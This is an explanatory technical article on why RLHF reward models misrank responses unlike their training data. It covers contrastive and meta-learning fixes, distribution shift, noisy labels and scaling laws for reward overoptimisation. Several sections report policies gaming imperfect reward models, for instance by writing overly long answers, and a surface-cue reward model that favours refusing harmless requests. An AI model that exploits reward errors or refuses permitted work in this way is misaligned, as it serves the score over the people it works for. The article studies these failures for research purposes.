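# Keeping reward models accurate on new responses with contrastive learning and meta-learning

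## Reward models, RLHF and the kinds of distribution shift

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred response should get the higher score. They then use the scores to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use the reward model in place of people, who could not compare every response that the language model produces during training.

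The language model changes as it trains, but the comparisons stay the same. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2024), a report from Fudan University, proposes two additions to reward-model training to address this problem. The first is a contrastive loss, which pulls the network's internal representations of matching inputs together and pushes those of other inputs apart. The second is meta-learning, which evaluates the network's parameters by how well they perform after a further update.

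RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version September 2026) describes it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used when a program can check the answer. RLHF is used for what programs can't check, mostly style and preferences that are hard to write down.

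### The pipeline

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI produced the SFT model by training GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

OpenAI then collected preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. To get more pairs from each labeller, OpenAI asked them to rank four to nine responses at once. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset, so the team kept all pairs from one prompt in the same batch. The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so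 a reward model can't come near 100% accuracy on these labels.

The third step trains the reward model on the pairs. The fourth trains the language model, called the policy from here on, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### From a pair to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that people prefer y_c to y_r is then

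P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

(Wang and colleagues print the same probability as a fraction too, but with a misprint in the denominator. The σ form is right.) Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Suppose a labeller prefers one summary of a news story to another, and the reward model gives the preferred summary a score of 1.3 and the other 0.5. The reward gap, the difference between the two scores, is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the model assigns a 69% probability to the labeller's choice, and the loss is 0.37.

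| Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Reward gap | Probability of the labelled choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 11.3 | 10.5 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only the gap between them. The added constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the loss never compares scores across prompts. OpenAI set the constant by shifting all scores before reinforcement learning so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Wang and colleagues saw such a shift during training, when scores rose over several passes through the data but the gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed.

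Separation is the average size of the reward gap between two responses, whichever scores higher. Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. A model that gives the chosen summary 0.5 and the rejected one 1.3 ranks them wrongly, but its separation is the same as if the scores were swapped. Doubling both scores doubles the separation without correcting the ranking. Separation can be measured on unlabelled responses, but ranking accuracy requires someone to judge which response is better.

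### The network

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took the SFT model and removed the layer that turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next token. What remains is a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, which maps a prompt and response to a representation h, a vector that typically holds a few thousand numbers. A new linear layer turns h into the score:

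r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here w is a vector of learned weights and b a constant. In the reward gap the constant drops out, which leaves

gap = w · (h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r)).

So the gap measures how far apart the two representations are along one direction, w. Two responses can have very different representations but almost equal scores if the difference is perpendicular to w. If the difference points the wrong way along w, the worse response gets the higher score. Contrastive losses act on h, so spreading the representations out does not guarantee a better ranking.

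Some developers train a second kind of network that takes both responses at once and outputs which is better. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of both kinds at Meta for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team used the single-response scores to guide reinforcement learning and the pairwise network as an additional check during evaluation. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues for the pairwise design on the grounds that, with unlimited data and perfect representations, it would not depend on which responses the training pairs came from, while a single-response reward model still would. The paper adds that with finite data, both may depend on it.

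### PPO and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting how far each update can move it. PPO also needs a value model, a network that predicts the reward from a partly written response, so that updates can reflect whether the response did better or worse than expected. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the value model starts from the reward model's weights.

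The score is not the whole reward. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces response y to prompt x, π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability for the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. For a response of 200 tokens, each about 6% more likely under the policy than under the SFT model, the logarithm is roughly 12. With β at 0.05, the value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the penalty is 0.6, so a score of 2.0 becomes a reward of 1.4.

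Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the policy's responses, which could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps them near those on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason suggests that developers could use a weaker penalty if the reward model ranked all responses accurately. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* are consistent with this, since runs with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models benefited from a smaller penalty coefficient β (0.0325), while runs with smaller reward models did not.

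Adding a constant to every score still makes no difference at this stage, since it raises the reward of every response equally. Multiplying the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A reward model with larger gaps between scores therefore changes the policy more, even when its rankings are identical. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since the same paper reports that PPO was quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges.

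### How the data can shift

Labellers compare responses to one set of prompts, written by one model or a mixture of models. The reward model later has to score responses to a possibly different set of prompts, written by the current policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write each distribution as a product, which makes the possible differences plain:

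- in the preference data: D_train(x, y) = ρ_label(x) · π_ref(y | x)
- during and after RLHF: D_θ(x, y) = ρ(x) · π_θ(y | x)

The first factor in each line is the distribution of prompts, and the second is the model that answers them. Prompt shift means the prompts differ from those in the preference data. Policy shift means the responses differ, because the policy has trained further or another model has replaced it. Data is out-of-distribution (OOD) if either or both shifts have occurred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting difference in how well the reward model predicts preferences.

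Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested prompt shift and policy shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit post summaries and tested them on comparisons of CNN and Daily Mail article summaries made by the same group of labellers. For policy shift, which they call response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and generated new responses with two versions of a Llama 3 model, the instruction-tuned version and the same model after further preference training. GPT-4 supplied the new labels.

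Shifts in prompts and shifts in responses can reduce a reward model's accuracy by different amounts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English summaries by translating the test prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Ranking accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Translation is convenient for this test because it can shift prompts and responses separately, and presumably doesn't change which summary is better. But it only crudely approximates how PPO changes a policy's writing, and the study used a single, fairly small model, so the results are at most weak evidence that response shifts reduce accuracy more than prompt shifts.

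Tang and colleagues also bound the error from using the learned score to estimate a policy's average true reward. This error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which is itself at most a prompt factor times a policy factor. If 90% of the labelled prompts ask for summaries and 10% for code, but users later ask for each half the time, the prompt factor is √(0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1), or about 1.67. If the labelled data contained no code at all, the factor would be infinite and the theorem would give no finite bound. The bound describes the worst case and concerns errors in the score, so it does not directly show how many pairs the model will misrank. Separating the two factors still helps with diagnosis, because they have different remedies. Labelling a different mix of prompts can lower the prompt factor. The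 policy factor can grow throughout reinforcement learning, and lowering it requires either adding newer responses to the preference data or keeping the policy's responses closer to those already labelled.

Their analysis assumes a fixed true reward, but what people prefer can also change. While training InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluations it asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeller could therefore prefer a compliant answer to a harmful request under the old instructions and reject it under the new ones, even with the same prompt and pair of responses. Meta also changed the questions it asked annotators over the course of the project, in response to user feedback, new features such as image generation, and failures that needed fixing. Such changes don't appear in the text of prompts or responses,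 so no amount of unlabelled text can correct for them.

### Adapting, generalising and training in rounds

A claim that a reward model "generalises" can mean one of two things. In adaptation, the developer already has unlabelled samples from the new distribution and uses them in training. In generalisation in the strict sense, the reward model scores samples from a distribution that was absent from its training. The summarisation test of Lin and colleagues is an example of the second, because the reward model was not trained on any news articles.

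The out-of-distribution experiment in the Fudan report tests adaptation. Wang and colleagues took their labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but the meta-learning step also used prompts from the datasets that served as the new domain, Oasst1 for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. Good results would show that the method can exploit unlabelled data from a known target, but not how well the reward model does on a target nobody anticipated. Even in adaptation, the unlabelled responses only show where the new distribution lies, so the reward model still has to learn which response is better from the old labels.

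Adaptation suits iterative RLHF, in which developers alternate between training the policy and updating the reward model to match it. They can sample the current policy at any time, so they always have access to unlabelled responses from the new distribution. OpenAI described such a loop in 2022, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons still came from supervised models. Developers usually buy new labels each round. Meta collected preferences in batches for its Llama 2 chat models and held out 1,000 examples from each batch as a test set (*Llama 2*, 2023). Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions of their model, with reward-model training as a regular step in the cycle. In *MetaRM* (2024), a separate paper on the Fudan report's meta-learning method, Dou, Liu and colleagues object that collecting labels continuously takes too much time and money. Their method reuses the original preference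 pairs in every round and needs only unlabelled responses from the new policy.

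## Why reward models misrank responses unlike their training data

Old preference pairs can train a reward model for a new policy only if they determine how to rank that policy's responses, and often they don't. A reward model can fit every labelled pair and still rely on the wrong feature of the chosen responses. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards responses that the model misranks because it relies on that feature.

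### Several rewards fit the same pairs

Suppose each response has just two features, quality and length, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of them. In every training pair, the chosen response is 1 unit higher in both quality and length. Weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on length give a reward gap of 1, and so do weights of 0.2 on quality and 0.8 on length. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 per pair in both cases, so it doesn't favor either set of weights.

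A new policy then produces a pair in which the better response has 1 unit more quality but is half a unit shorter.

| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Gap on each training pair | Gap on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 |

The first model ranks the new pair correctly, but the second does not. The third model doubles the second's weights, which doubles its separation and lowers its training loss, but it still misranks the new pair. When the weights sum to 1, any model with less than a third of the weight on quality misranks the new pair. Adding more training pairs of the same kind would not help, because all these weights would fit them equally well. The data would need some pairs in which the better response is shorter.

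Real preference data are less tidy than this, and a real network has thousands of features to weigh, but the labels still don't fully determine how it weighs them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this weighting depends on chance. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data (standard deviation 0.6 points).

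The agreement broke down once the researchers used the models to select responses. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, at every model size. Several of the 16 may have been about equally good, so this alone is weak evidence. But reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the selected responses much lower scores than the model that had selected them, and reward models from the same run gave scores in between. During RLHF, the correlation between different models' rankings fell further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. So what each model rewarded depended partly on its pretraining seed, which accuracy on held-out pairs had not revealed.

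Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining the scores of five reward models helped, especially if the five came from different pretraining runs, but could not remove errors that all five shared. Summarisation policies trained for factual accuracy still became too terse, and those trained on people's judgements of summary quality still became too wordy.

### Accuracy on other people's data

Besides the translation test, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the prompts, the responses or both, at rates they controlled. Accuracy again fell more when they corrupted the responses. Even with completely random prompts, it fell less than they expected, which suggests that this reward model scored summaries largely without using the posts they summarised. This shortcut could work well on the training pairs, where presumably most summaries were at least about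 the right post.

The reward model was also overconfident. In the translation test, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points when the responses changed language. When words were corrupted, its confidence at first fell more slowly than its accuracy, and caught up only when the text was close to nonsense. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that corrupted words resemble any real shift, and note that the original labels may no longer be correct for heavily corrupted responses.

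In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on real datasets, using three of helpfulness comparisons and three of harmlessness comparisons. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on the others of the same kind, without training on any examples from those. Because they were studying whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one, they first trained a small reward model on the original labels, used it to relabel other pairs, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new labels.

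Reward models' gains on the dataset they were trained on often shrank or reversed on other datasets. One large model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its small teacher by 1.48 points on held-out pairs from that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning pulls the network's representations towards features specific to the training dataset. To test this, they added a penalty for moving the representations away from those of the pretrained model. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised the lead over the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Across all settings, their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But a model trained with it on HelpSteer3 was 0.33 points better than its teacher on that dataset and 2.61 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness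 data.

These results fit the two-feature example, since the pretrained representations may contain useful features that training on a single preference dataset does nothing to preserve. But the datasets differ in their annotators and instructions as well as their text, so some of the lost accuracy may come from people applying a different standard. A reward model's accuracy also depends on the distribution it is tested on. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 was a much weaker predictor of which reward model would improve a policy than accuracy on prompts close to those in the policy's training.

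### Shrinking gaps

Dou and colleagues observed a different symptom. They sampled two responses from the policy for each of 1,000 random prompts and calculated the difference between the two reward model scores. The variance of these differences fell as PPO proceeded. They conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell responses apart, which their meta-learning method is designed to fix.

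The measurement uses no labels, so it shows how far apart the scores are, but not whether they rank the responses correctly. A smaller gap could also mean that the responses are closer in quality. PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely, and a policy that has learned to produce them consistently will produce fewer bad ones to compare them with.

The variance of the score gap between two sampled responses can fall without any change in the reward model. For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, which score 1.3 and 0.5. If the policy produces each half the time, two independent samples differ half the time, always by 0.8, so the variance of the gap is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. Once PPO has raised the probability of the higher-scoring response to 90%, two samples differ only 18% of the time and the variance is 0.12, though the reward model scores and ranks the two responses as before.

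Scores for new responses may bunch together because the reward model fails to distinguish them, as Dou and colleagues favour, or because the responses really are closer in quality. Telling which requires people to label the new responses. If they still see clear differences, the first explanation is correct.

Ranking accuracy can fall under either explanation. Suppose the reward gap equals the true difference in quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true difference is 1, the error reverses the ranking about 2% of the time. If the true difference is 0.2, it does so about 34% of the time, even though the reward model is just as precise. Each of these mistakes does little harm, because the two responses are nearly equally good. Together they matter more, because error makes up a growing share of what PPO learns from the score differences. Stretching the gaps wouldn't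 help, because it would stretch the errors by the same factor.

### Noisy labels and surface patterns

The labels themselves can be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who compared responses for the company. To find doubtful labels in HH-RLHF, Wang's team trained ten reward models on the same pairs, shuffled into a different order each time, and averaged the ten reward gaps (chosen minus rejected) for each pair. The mean gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that on average the models scored the rejected response higher even after training on a label that favoured the chosen one.

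Wang and colleagues then sorted the validation pairs by mean gap into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of those with the most negative gaps. In one pair with a mean gap near zero (0.0027), the user wanted help with a running routine. The chosen response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the rejected one asked what kind of program they were looking for.

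The ten models were trained on the same pairs and differed only in the order of the data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with a common pretraining run tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-4 may share some of those mistakes, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The doubtful pairs still harm training. Wang and colleagues split the training set into tenths by mean gap and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths improved the results.

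Random labelling mistakes need not reverse a reward model's rankings. If people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and a fifth of the labels then flip at random, A still wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons. The reward gap that fits the labels falls from 2.2 to about 1.05 but stays positive, though the developer needs more pairs to estimate the smaller gap reliably. Mistakes that correlate with a feature of the responses are worse. If tired labellers tend to pick the longer response, their labels train the reward model to give length more weight, and collecting more labels from them makes it fit that bias more closely.

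Training only on very clean pairs can also cause overfitting. When Wang and colleagues trained on the tenth of pairs with the largest mean gaps, the training loss quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose, and some other tenths gave better reward models. They attribute this to surface patterns. In one such pair, with a mean gap of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one supplies an address. A network can rank this pair correctly by detecting that one response begins with "No" and the other with "Yes", but a reward model that relied on this cue would also favour refusing harmless requests. Softened labels, which set the target probability for the chosen response somewhat below 1, improved performance considerably. With these labels, an easy pattern alone could no longer bring the loss close to zero.

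### Optimisation finds the errors

In the tests described so far, only Eisenstein and colleagues chose responses for their scores, but RLHF does this constantly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so any procedure that favours high scores favours overrated responses as well as good ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality plus an independent error and both follow a normal distribution. Of any rise in the score, the share that reflects a real improvement is then

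Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the error has the same variance as true quality, half of the rise in score reflects better quality. If the error has a quarter of that variance, 80% does. Under these assumptions, true quality rises less than the score but never falls.

For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to change as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. Beyond some point, extra length stops helping, but the score keeps rising. The researchers mention seeing policies in other experiments write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

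Measuring this with human judges would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs to serve as proxies. They then tracked the gold score while optimising a policy against each proxy, both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

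The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in gold score followed

- for best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, it reaches its maximum of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Choosing among 22,000 would bring the gain back down to 0.75, even though the proxy score of the chosen response would be higher.

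Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Perhaps surprisingly, larger policies did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

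One of their side experiments bears on underdetermination. Training the proxy for four passes over the same preference pairs gave no better gold score than training it for one, but a single pass over four times as many pairs gave a much better score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. In the same experiments, smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such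 as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fill a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, the effect of the amount of preference data. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning behind the first limit is short. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so a comparison gives information only about the two responses in it. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The best of 2M draws lies, on average, no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, and no policy can do better by using those comparisons.

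A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The team varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gold score each time. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between the √(log M) and log M curves was statistically clear only for the larger proxies. Returns diminish quickly under either curve, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by just 40%. The result also implies that with ten times as many comparisons, a developer can train for about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, but going much further risks overoptimisation.

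Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiments with random label noise, which changed about a third of the labels. The curve still fitted, though slightly less closely, which supports the view that random mistakes slow learning more than they misdirect it. Oddly, the theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other's. Nothing learned from one response would then apply to another, yet a reward model is meant to apply what it learns to other responses. The experiments used only best-of-n and a reweighting of responses sampled from the original model. They did not update a policy, so no policy could start writing in a new way.

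In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a small reward model learned to imitate the numerical scores of a stronger "expert" model. During reinforcement learning, the policy overoptimised the reward model within 200 training steps in every round, even though updates between rounds brought its scores back into line with the expert's. A version that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably harder to overoptimise.

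A fixed reward does not always become unreliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, using a judge's estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct as the reward. The judge was calibrated on answers from four other models and then frozen before the policy was trained. When all 25,600 responses from each run were checked against an answer key, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the difference between the two stayed flat throughout training. This result may not extend to a large model that learns from people's preferences about style or helpfulness, because the questions had answers that a key could settle and a small policy may be poor at finding a judge's mistakes.

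### A bound with three terms

The coverage bound from the previous section covers only one source of error. Tang and colleagues combine it with two others. They compare the objective that a developer can measure, which uses the learned reward and a limited sample of responses, with the objective under the true reward. The difference is at most the sum of three terms:

| Source of error | Size of the term | What reduces it |
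|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)) | More prompts, or more responses per prompt |
| Reward shift | C · √L | A more accurate reward model, or labelled data closer to the policy's responses |
| KL clipping | β · average change in the log ratio due to clipping | A higher clipping threshold |

In the first row, n is the number of prompts, K is now the number of responses to each prompt, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A few responses have extreme log ratios between the policy and the SFT model, which can destabilise training, so developers commonly cut the ratio off at thresholds τ and −τ. In the second row, C is the coverage coefficient and L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution.

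Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.14. The reward-shift term can be larger. If the prompts stay the same but 90% of the policy's responses are now in a style that made up 10% of the labelled ones, the coverage coefficient is √(0.9²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9), or about 2.85, and a root-mean-square error of 0.1 can become an error as large as 0.28. Evaluating on ten times as many prompts would cut the sampling term to 0.04 but would not change the 0.28. Clipping usually matters less. Clipping a log ratio of 12 to 10 changes that response's penalty by 0.1, and the clipping term averages such changes over all responses.

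The theorem has three assumptions. The first is that the labelled data cover the policy's responses, meaning that anything the policy can produce has some chance of appearing in the reward model's training distribution, and that C is finite. The other two are that the squared error on the training distribution and the average size of the log ratio are both finite. The basic version also treats the policy as fixed before the evaluation prompts are drawn. A second version lets the developer use those prompts to choose the policy, but its sampling term is larger.

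The two-feature example breaks the coverage assumption. Quality and length always rise together in its training pairs, so a response that gains quality and loses length has zero probability of appearing. C is then infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, which is appropriate because two reward models with the same training error disagree about that response. If such responses were merely rare in the training data, C would be finite but large.

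The reward-shift term will be too pessimistic for most changes in the data. It is exact only when the policy favours each response in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it. Training against the score pushes the policy roughly towards this pattern, but a change in users' prompts would match it only by accident. The term also depends on L, which measures error against the true reward, and preference pairs show only which of two responses people chose. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, developers typically can't observe the true reward, so they can't compute the term for a real reward model.

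## How to test whether a reward model still ranks correctly

A developer can't observe the true reward, but can check the reward model against human judgments. The developer first samples responses from the current policy on the target prompts, asks people to compare a few hundred pairs, and measures the fraction that the reward model ranks correctly, along with the sampling error. The next step is to check the reward model's calibration and the quality of the response it picks as the best of n. Training a policy with the reward model comes last because it takes the most resources.

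### Separation is not accuracy

Testing whether a reward model ranks responses correctly requires labels, although you can compute the gaps between its scores without them. Suppose a prompt has three responses whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C.

| Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Mean gap | Mean gap after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.13 | 1.63 |
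| 3, 2, 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.33 | 1.63 |

Multiplying the scores by ten changes only the mean gap, and reversing them changes only the rankings.

Normalising means subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. It puts reward models with different output ranges on one scale, so a developer can compare their separation, or replace one with another without changing the effective strength of the KL penalty. Normalising can't correct a ranking, and it can magnify noise if the developer does it separately for each prompt, as in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO. With two responses to a prompt, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of −10 and 10.

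The separation between a reward model's scores affects how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores for the initial policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, this variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. If V falls by a factor of a thousand, this lower bound on the time grows tenfold. The bound applies to increases in both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is.

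They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong public reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by compressing the ground truth's scores without changing their order. On a common scale, this perfectly accurate sixth model had a variance of 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five, and the true reward rose much more slowly under it than under less accurate models. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations cover only early training and seven reward functions, counting the ground truth. With longer training against an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

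High variance did not make up for poor rankings. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues also tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. Because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match. So a measure of separation alone, such as the difference function that Dou and colleagues maximise in their meta-learning method, can indicate that training will be slow, but not that the policy will improve.

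### Which responses to label

The test responses should come from the policy whose responses the reward model will score. In the experiment with five mixtures, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have picked the worse one for this policy.

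In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found less benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the training labels each time, and used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. They then measured how well accuracy predicted the quality of the optimised policy. For PPO, accuracy on the policy's own responses was a slightly better predictor than accuracy on the original responses in *RewardBench* (2024), an early public benchmark, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.61. For best-of-n sampling, it was a worse predictor, at 0.64 against 0.75.

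The two results may be compatible. Random label flips probably weaken a reward model on all kinds of responses, so almost any test set would reveal the damage. Razin and colleagues' models differed in which responses they were trained on, which is closer to what happens when a policy shifts.

As Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO's results. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained a top-ranked response and a middling one, presumably because a policy trained with PPO soon produces few bad responses. For best-of-n sampling, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative.

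A drop in accuracy on new pairs can have more than one cause. The developer can separate prompt shift from policy shift by also labelling pairs from the SFT model on the new prompts and pairs from the new policy on the old prompts. If two labellers disagree more often on the new pairs than on the old ones, at least part of the drop probably comes from the new responses being closer in quality.

### How many pairs

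An accuracy p measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70% on 500 pairs this is about 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from 66% to 74%. Detecting a fall takes more pairs than many developers might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with separate sets of old and new pairs, each set needs about

n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

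If the old accuracy comes from a very large test set, its error is negligible and about half as many new pairs will do.

| Fall from 70% | New pairs needed if the old accuracy has negligible error | Pairs needed in each set otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 170 | 350 |
| 5 points | 680 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 4,200 | 8,400 |

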